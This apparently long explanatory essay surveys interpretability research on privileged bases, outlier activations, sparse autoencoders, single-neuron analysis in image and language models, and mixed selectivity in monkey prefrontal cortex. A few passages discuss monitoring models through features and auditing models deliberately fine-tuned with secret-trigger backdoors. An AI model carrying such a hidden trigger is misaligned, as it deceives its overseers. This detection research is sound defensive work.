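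Both methods usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proved that if the gains differ and stay where they are, the coordinates of an RMSNorm model can only swap places or change sign. Coordinate 17 of one model might then be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function. But multiplying the gains into the reading matrices makes every rotation possible again. A model's stored weights may therefore have preferred axes that its behaviour doesn't depend on.

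### Coordinates that grow too large

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large language models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, no coordinate should stand out, because each feature would spread its effect over all d coordinates, contributing roughly 1/√d of its size to each, or about 3 per cent when d is 1,280.

Elhage and colleagues reproduced this in their work on privileged bases, using a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are extreme. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and so should the coordinates of a stream without preferred axes. The kurtosis of their model's activations was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

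They first suspected LayerNorm, but the large coordinates remained when they replaced it with a version with no preferred axes. Next they considered rounding errors, which depend on the coordinates because computers store each number with limited precision. But rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss.

They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. Both learned as well as an ordinary model. In the model whose layers all shared one rotation, the large coordinates disappeared from the stream and reappeared in the coordinates that the layers computed in. In the model where every read and write had its own rotation, they almost disappeared there too. So the large coordinates seem to arise because all the layers work in the same coordinates, and the model doesn't need them to perform well.

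The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimizer that turns each error into a change of the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it takes the same step whichever axes are used. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradient. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (5, 0). Ignoring the learning rate, Adam's first step has size (1, 0). In the rotated coordinates of the earlier example, the gradient is (3, 4) and Adam's step is (1, 1), which becomes (1.4, −0.2) when rotated back. The same training data therefore produce a different model depending on the axes. Elhage and colleagues thought Adam was the most likely cause but did not claim to have proved it.

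In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, even though gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

They concluded that Adam is the primary cause, but a second set of experiments makes the story less simple. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, built a variant called OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's running estimates in randomly rotated coordinates. They also changed two parts of the model, giving normalization a single gain for all coordinates and allowing attention heads to attend to nothing. In models with 130 million parameters, they found the following:

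| Optimizer | Gains | Heads may attend to nothing | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | single | yes | 140 |
| Gradient descent | single | yes | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | single | yes | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | single | no | 323 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | yes | 381 |

When either architectural change was missing, models trained with OrthoAdam had more extreme values than models trained with Adam and both changes. Adam therefore matters a great deal, but it can't be the only cause.

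Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view at a larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They replaced Adam in most of the network with Muon, an optimizer that does not rescale weights one by one. They also used a single gain and added a matrix that spreads out large values from the embedding. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 0.04 with all three changes, but it ranged from 67 to 1,575 when only some of the changes were made. Average scores on ten benchmarks were 41.5 with Adam and 41.4 with all three changes. The team then trained a model with all three changes on a trillion tokens, and no large coordinates appeared.

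### What a large coordinate stands for

The very largest coordinates do not seem to hold the most important features. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) examined Pythia-410m, an open model that its developers trained several times from different random starts. The three largest coordinates were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Within a run, the top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000, and they stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text.

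These values occur mainly at a single token, usually the first, and help draw attention to it. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention even when no earlier token is relevant, and it tends to put the surplus on the first token. In a partly trained Pythia-410m, removing the three large coordinates together reduced attention to this token by 0.08, whereas removing any one of them reduced it by at most 0.015, so the coordinates share a function. But a coordinate that takes nearly the same value whatever the text can't indicate whether the text is about rivers or banks. Removing such coordinates can still damage the model, so a drop in performance after removing a coordinate doesn't show that it represents anything about the input.

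Other coordinates are unusually large at every token, and Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with them. If this is confirmed, these few coordinates would be a better guide to features than a random direction. Their index numbers would still mean little outside one family of models. Sweeney found that fine-tuned versions of a model keep 96 to 100 per cent of its coordinates in the same positions, but that only 0.5 to 3.1 per cent form a stable match between models from separate training runs.

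Engineers already replace the residual stream's axes when compressing models. Large coordinates make it hard to store activations in four bits, because the 16 available values must cover the extremes, which leaves very coarse steps for the ordinary values. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the model before rounding, which removes the large coordinates without changing what the model computes. The four-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model kept 99 per cent of the original's performance on tasks without worked examples.

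### How a sparse autoencoder works

Without a useful list of coordinates, researchers have to search for directions. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. The dictionary has more directions than x has dimensions, to allow for superposition.

The first step, encoding, computes one number for each direction:

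f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

Here Wₑ is a table of weights, and b_d and bₑ are constants. Each number fᵢ is the activation of one hidden unit, called a latent, and the ReLU sets many of them to zero. The second step, decoding, multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds the results:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Every dᵢ has length 1. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce the loss

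‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

averaged over a great many activation vectors. The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces x. The second charges for every bit of activation, at a price λ that the researcher chooses. Without it, the autoencoder could spend two latents on each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative, and copy x perfectly while revealing nothing. If the directions could have any length, it could also avoid the charge by making them long and the activations tiny.

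The researcher then collects the passages on which a latent is most active and looks for what they have in common. Changing fᵢ and observing the output provides a separate test, because the loss does not depend on what the model does with x.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, made this the standard method. They studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion of the layer's activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. They judged the typical latent interpretable, and showed that several had specific effects on the model's output without matching any neuron. The MLP activations they studied have a privileged basis, but other researchers have used the same method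 on the residual stream, which has no neurons to analyze instead.

The team had first tried to train models whose neurons each represented a single feature, but gave up because training on text can favour neurons that mix features, even when the model has enough dimensions. Suppose one neuron, either on or off, has to help predict the next token, and four equally common features A, B, C and D each call for a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

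### Where the dictionaries fall short

An autoencoder always returns a list of directions, but Bricken and colleagues knew of no satisfactory metric for judging whether the list was right. This has caused much of the trouble with autoencoders since then. The documented failures listed in Shi and colleagues' 2026 survey include features that split into several latents and dictionaries that change with the random seed.

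The loss helps to explain the splitting. Suppose a network represents "red" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), so a red square produces (1, 1). An autoencoder with one latent for each reproduces this exactly, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If it also has a third latent for red squares, pointing along the diagonal, it can reproduce the same vector with a single activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room and red squares are common, training will tend to add the third latent, although the network has no separate feature for red squares. The "red" latent then stays at zero for red squares, so anyone who uses it to detect redness will miss them.

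So the contents of a dictionary depend on its size, and a larger one isn't just a smaller one with extra entries. Because training starts from random directions, it can also produce different dictionaries with similar losses, much as the 50 versions of the fly model reached similar errors with different settings. This is a serious problem for somebody who wants a parts list. A second anatomist who looks at a fly's optic lobe may draw some boundaries differently but will find the T4 cells again.

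Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored the latents with a common automatic method. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description, and a language model then uses the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activate the latent. In many settings, the latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The method can detect some failures, since scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

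The likely reason is that text itself is sparse. Most words are absent from most passages, and a random network preserves enough of this sparsity for an autoencoder to find latents that respond to a single word, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between trained and random networks that did not show up in the usual scores. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in random networks the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

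Shi and colleagues report a related 2026 finding by Korznikov and others, this time with ordinary trained networks. Autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses those directions, unless the researcher also reports a random baseline's score.

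Dictionaries also leave part of the activations unexplained, which Shi and colleagues call "dark matter" in their survey. Some of it comes from the penalty on activation. If a feature has the value a, the autoencoder gives it the value f, and nothing else is active, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder outputs 0.9 for a feature of strength 1 and 0 for one of strength 0.08. Newer designs avoid this error by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents, 32 in most of Heap and colleagues' experiments, but they discard the rest. Errors also accumulate when researchers replace the activations of several layers with reconstructions.

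### What the features are still good for

Some of these criticisms have a fair answer. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still does something, even if it only passes on the sparse structure of its input, so an autoencoder that finds single-word latents there may be describing the network correctly. The problem would then be the scores, which are higher for latents that are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues call the scores useful but insufficient, and still think that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation.

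The instability matters less to those who never expected a unique dictionary. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description, although they found similar features in different models. Williams and colleagues' view that units should serve a purpose also makes uniqueness less important. If changing a latent reliably changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way, the latent is useful for that purpose, whether or not another random seed would have produced it. This reply is sound, but it depends on evidence from interventions because, as Shi and colleagues stress, a latent can match its description very well without the network using it at all.

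Researchers find that recovered features help with detection and intervention in particular settings. They use the features to monitor a model for a concept, steer its output, edit what it has learned, trace which parts contribute to an answer, and compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Others use them to compare networks with brains.

Most of these uses can work even if the dictionary is missing some features. A monitor for one concept needs a latent that tracks that concept, and the user can test it on labelled examples without knowing what the rest of the dictionary contains. But someone who wants to rule out a hidden behaviour has no labelled examples of it and needs a complete dictionary, which no sparse autoencoder has yet achieved. Partly for this reason, some researchers have gone back to MLP neurons, which can be listed completely.

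## Single neurons in image and language models, re-examined in 2026

Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. By 2023 most researchers had given up on describing the individual neurons of models like this, because so many seemed to make no sense. In 2026 several groups argued that giving up had been a mistake, or at least premature.

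### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and his colleagues found a car detector. Its most famous puzzle, neuron 4e:55, responded strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in the last layer were especially confusing. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, researchers at the time thought people could understand only about 5 per cent of them.

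A circuit provided stronger evidence than mixed neurons alone, since neurons can become mixed by accident. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a car feature whose signal appeared to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. They showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none published since.

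Neurons in language models looked even less promising. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the neuron had turned out not to be a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in their one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

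A low score can mean that the neuron responds to unrelated things or that the explanation is bad. Most researchers attributed low scores to the neurons, but Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, later attributed them to the explanations.

### A second look at InceptionV1

In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread both the neuron and the circuit. In 高's account of the new findings, neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The "dog neurons" in the circuit respond to objects with two matching sides seen head-on, such as a car from the front. The car signal passes through them and later divides between the circuits that classify cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no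 later neuron reads the combination in which "car" was supposed to be stored.

Part of the confusion came from images that researchers make by adjusting random noise until it excites a neuron, a technique Olah had listed among the advantages of studying networks. InceptionV1's training pictures included far more dogs than cars, and the adjustment tends to get stuck on fur and snouts. Fur raises the neuron's activation slightly, even though the neuron's function isn't to detect fur. Cammarata's team now keeps the adjustment close to how real pictures activate the neuron, and also looks for whatever suppresses the neuron most.

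Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the small models, while separate neurons covered specific cars in the large models.

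The harshest test cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

Cammarata takes this as evidence against superposition, which should be most severe where a network has the least room. However, Elhage and colleagues' toy network also merged features when it ran short of room, if those features tended to occur together. Detectors for neighbouring angles respond to many of the same curves, so the toy network gives some reason to expect them to merge. The experiment is much weaker evidence about rare, unrelated features, such as a language model's knowledge of little-known people.

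The V-shape explanation could also be a product of hindsight. A cat's face and a car's front do share a V shape, but most pairs of pictures share something. This explanation deserves more credit than most because it also covers flames and fireboats, which nobody would expect from "cats and cars". *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a less encouraging result for AlexNet, an older image classifier. Its neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. AlexNet predates the architectural improvements, so this result is compatible with Cammarata's.

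### What counts as one job

Neurons in most recent language models are a little more complicated than those in InceptionV1. Each computes two numbers from the residual stream. The first passes through a nonlinear function and acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. The neuron's activation is their product, and the neuron adds this activation times a fixed vector, w, to the stream. If the gate is at 5, a second number of 2 makes the neuron add 10w, while −2 makes it add −10w, which pushes the stream in the opposite direction. Cammarata therefore treats positive and negative activations as two "poles" and describes each separately.

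In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Each neuron has two poles, so if the poles were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could differ.

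Cammarata warns that the figure depends on where one sets the thresholds. Qwen's Titanic neuron is most active on text about the ship, but it also activates weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines, so whether it has a single function depends on which activations are weak enough to ignore. The tools also make mistakes. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it analysed only the preceding text. In the smaller samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but kept one in the essay because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

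He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron started by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

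This is a plausible account of how such neurons arise, and researchers can check it by following a neuron through training. But a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. 高 gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and reaches broccoli by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. Knowing this history would not help anyone guess what else activates the neuron. A description is more useful if it predicts activations on text that its writer hasn't seen.

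Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions in this way. Their team at Goodfire, which included Cammarata, had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a description of each. Another model, given only the description, then had to predict the neuron's behaviour:

- It could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
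- It estimated the neuron's activation at each token in passages where the neuron is highly active. When the researchers silenced the neuron and put these estimates in its place, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a repair could at best undo.
- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text rarely has anything to do with the neuron's subject. Text about Colorado would be harder to tell from text about Utah than from a recipe. The second test is the most convincing because a vague description would not produce the right numbers, but it covers only high activations.

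Tigges and colleagues also changed how they defined a neuron's job, because a network may handle two passages in the same way even if they look unrelated to a reader. They traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later parts of the network used it, then grouped activations with similar causes and uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

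Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. A description of the inputs would be unlikely to connect these questions, but both answers contain "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper), which is what the neuron adds to the output. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention the name. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

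This partly answers the old objection, since unrelated inputs do not imply unrelated outputs. But the word "John" refers to two different things. The neuron is useful for explaining why the model outputs "John" but poor for detecting discussion of the Gospels, so whether it has a single function depends on how it is used.

### How many neurons a task needs

Readable neurons are of little use if every task involves hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Until recently, most assumed that circuits made of neurons would be far too large.

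In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. They used 300 pairs of sentences to score each neuron's influence on these relative probabilities, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and tested that set on 40 other pairs.

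They judged a circuit by its faithfulness and completeness. In a made-up example, the full model prefers "are" by 5 points, and the preference falls to 0 when every neuron is set to its average value. If the circuit alone, with all other neurons at their averages, gives a preference of 4.5, its faithfulness is 4.5/5, or 0.9. If the rest of the model, with the circuit's neurons at their averages, still gives a preference of 0.5, the circuit's completeness is 0.5/5, or 0.1. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because it shows that the neurons outside the circuit contribute little to the preference on their own.

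Earlier comparisons used the outputs of the MLP blocks, after each block had mixed its neurons' activations into the coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves and got circuits about a hundred times smaller. They attribute this to the activations' privileged basis, which the outputs lack. With a better method of scoring influence, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, matching circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents.

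They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

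This is strong evidence that those neurons do what their descriptions suggest, but the other 234 influential neurons still need an explanation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

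Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs on ordinary text. This mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons needed rose, because the total grew much faster than the share fell.

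| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The title overstates what these numbers show. They measure how many neurons there are to read, but each neuron in a larger model may be just as easy to understand as one in a smaller model. Cammarata claims that 90 per cent of poles have one main job, but inneratom-ai has yet to publish a test of this. Larger models also tend to have lower losses, so 2.9 per cent allows them less absolute error, which may account for some of the rise. Still, following a large model's whole computation would mean dealing with 286,000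 neurons for a single token.

The study also qualifies the 92.2 per cent figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one always-on shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this also happens in the model Goodfire tested.

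### Why neurons can be cleaner than the residual stream

Even if neurons are mostly readable, superposition may still occur elsewhere in a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that the residual stream stores extra features along nearly perpendicular directions, but that the MLP neurons do not. She limits this claim to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity does not have to compress anything.

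The sizes of the two parts make this plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and 458,752 neurons write to it, or 112 per dimension. Their output vectors have to overlap even if each neuron represents exactly one thing. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. If they are right, the layers cannot avoid the overlap by each using the stream differently.

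Linsefors's other main reason is interference. A layer can tolerate some noise in its input, because the nonlinear function can remove small errors. If the neurons were also in superposition, each layer would add more noise, and she doubts that correcting it would be worthwhile. She also cites the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which divides a model's weights into components. With this method, the MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons, which suggests that components don't have to share neurons.

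Her view fits the fact that MLP layers have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. In an MLP layer, a feature spread over 50 neurons passes through 50 separate nonlinearities, each affected by whatever else is active. A feature with its own neuron avoids most of this interference, while a feature in the residual stream gains nothing by aligning with a coordinate.

But sparsity can outweigh this advantage, as it did in the toy network whose hidden neurons became polysemantic when features were rare. Adler and Shavit's result is also consistent with a layer computing many more features than it has neurons. Linsefors is therefore predicting what training produces, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports her but is not conclusive.

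### The same neuron in another training run

A readable neuron would be more useful if it reappeared in every similar model, as T4 cells do in every fly. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first version, they searched the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated best with its own.

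With so many candidates, some will correlate well by chance. The researchers repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other versions. This mixing is roughly like a rotation and removes the privileged basis. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8, and its best match among the mixed neurons has 0.2, the excess is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess, averaged over the other versions, was above 0.5.

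In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons counted as universal. The share was about 4 per cent in GPT-2 Small and just over 1 per cent in a small Pythia model. Most of the universal neurons had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, one to medical text and another to a comma just before the current token. One made the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years.

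*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five versions of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7 per cent a quarter of the way through to 5.7 per cent at three quarters, and over 80 per cent of universal neurons stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. The exact share means little because it depends on the threshold used. The final share was 11.3 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 per cent with a threshold of 0.6.

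Nandan and colleagues also silenced all the universal neurons, which changed the model's predictions a great deal, and then all the others, which changed them very little. The others make up about 95 per cent of the neurons, so this result is surprising enough to be worth repeating in a larger model. Silencing universal neurons did by far the most damage in the first layer.

In the fly, by contrast, Schlegel and colleagues estimated that 99 per cent of the neurons in one brain had a close counterpart in another. The comparison is rough because they matched neurons mainly by shape, whereas Gurnee and colleagues matched artificial neurons by activity. If 90 per cent of poles in a language model have one main job and only a few per cent of neurons recur, most readable neurons probably have no exact match in the next training run. Nobody has made both measurements on the same model. One possible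 reason for the lack of matches is that each training run divides concepts among neurons differently. If one run produces a neuron for all cars and another produces separate neurons for lorries and taxis, the same concepts recur but the neurons correlate poorly.

This limits the value of a catalogue of neurons, because researchers who label every neuron in one model must do most of the work again for the next. Goodfire uses AI agents to write the descriptions, so repeating the work may be practical.

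### What a readable neuron leaves unexplained

Cammarata's essay attracted much praise, but some experienced researchers objected to it in comments to MIT Technology Review, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

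Potts commented in October, before Goodfire published its technical results and before Shone and Dunlap's work appeared. Those results provide evidence for the essay's view, at least for the models tested. His other complaint, that the underlying problems are no easier, is harder to answer, and so is Hilton's. Most neurons could have one main function while researchers still understand almost nothing about how a model works, because describing every neuron doesn't explain how they work together.

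Nanda never thought neurons were hopeless as a unit of analysis, since he was a senior author of the study of universal neurons in GPT-2. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained that by December 2025 his team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. Someone with that aim would value a better unit of analysis mainly if it improved results on those problems.

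In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, which makes them convenient but not clearly better.

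Researchers also can't tell from the weights alone which neurons influence which, because neurons communicate through the crowded residual stream. Suppose one neuron writes "Colorado" to the stream, another reads "jazz" from it, and their directions overlap by 0.1. According to the weights, the first excites the second with a strength of 0.1. If no text ever activates both, this connection does nothing, but in the weights it looks the same as one that matters.

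In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that the problem would remain even with a perfect set of features, because the features would still have to pass through the same narrow stream. An earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections whose two ends were never active together across millions of tokens. Researchers can discard connections that go unused on a large sample of text, but an unusual input might still use one of them.

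That worry applies to most of the results of 2026, because researchers measured them largely on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that mechanistic interpretability was originally meant, in part, to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations does little damage on average, but the average doesn't show the effect on a behaviour that appears once in a billion tokens. A neuron's description is likewise based only on the texts that have activated it so far.

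Shone and Dunlap came closest to testing for hidden behaviour. They took models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave, for example when a secret trigger appears, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. It works because fine-tuning mostly reuses neurons that already had a function, so a change in one of them is a clue. If a model acquired a behaviour during its original training, there would be no earlier version of the model to use for comparison.

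Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Neuroscientists faced the same choice between single cells and combinations when they recorded from monkey prefrontal cortex, where many neurons respond to several things at once.

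## Monkey prefrontal cortex: neurons that respond to mixtures

The prefrontal cortex lies behind the forehead and is important for planning, following rules and keeping things in mind. Physiologists who recorded there often looked for neurons that responded to a single aspect of a task, and often found some. But they also found many that responded to combinations of several aspects. These combinations differed between neurons and followed no obvious arrangement in the tissue.

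In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that prefrontal neurons must do more than one job. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons, so if each neuron could do only one job, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three tasks. They also conclude that the activity of one such multipurpose neuron can't be interpreted without knowing what the others are doing.

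Even with an electrode in the right brain region, a neuroscientist can find neurons that can't be understood individually. This counts against the view that mixed neurons make artificial networks harder to study than brains.

### A memory task with 24 conditions

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues published the best-known experiment on such neurons in 2013. Two monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. The first object was one of four, and the second was one of the remaining three. After a delay, the monkey did one of two tasks. In the recognition task, it watched another sequence and released a bar if it matched the original. In the recall task, it saw three objects together and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions.

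The team analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. One responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly during recognition than recall. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only during recall and only after object C. The second neuron's response is not the sum of separate effects of the first object, the second object and the task, so its mixed selectivity is nonlinear.

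Physiologists usually call a neuron selective for the task if its average response differs between the two tasks. This test can miss neurons that carry information about the task. Suppose a neuron fires ten times a second for object A during recognition and for object B during recall, and is silent for the other two combinations. Its average is five in both tasks, so it fails the test. But someone who knows from other neurons that the object was A can tell from this neuron which task the monkey is doing.

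Rigotti and colleagues tested how much information of this kind the neurons carried by altering the recorded responses so that every neuron had the same average in both tasks, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. A decoding program had identified the task from the original responses with a peak accuracy of nearly 100 per cent. With the altered responses, it was at chance early in the trial, when the monkey had not yet seen any objects for the task to combine with. Its accuracy rose steadily as the monkey saw the objects, and increased further when the program read more neurons. The team got similar results when they removed selectivity for the first or the second object.

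### Why nonlinear mixing helps

A neuron that responds to combinations of variables makes some decisions possible for a downstream neuron that can only compute a linear readout. A linear readout multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, the downstream neuron may need to fire when exactly one of them is 1.

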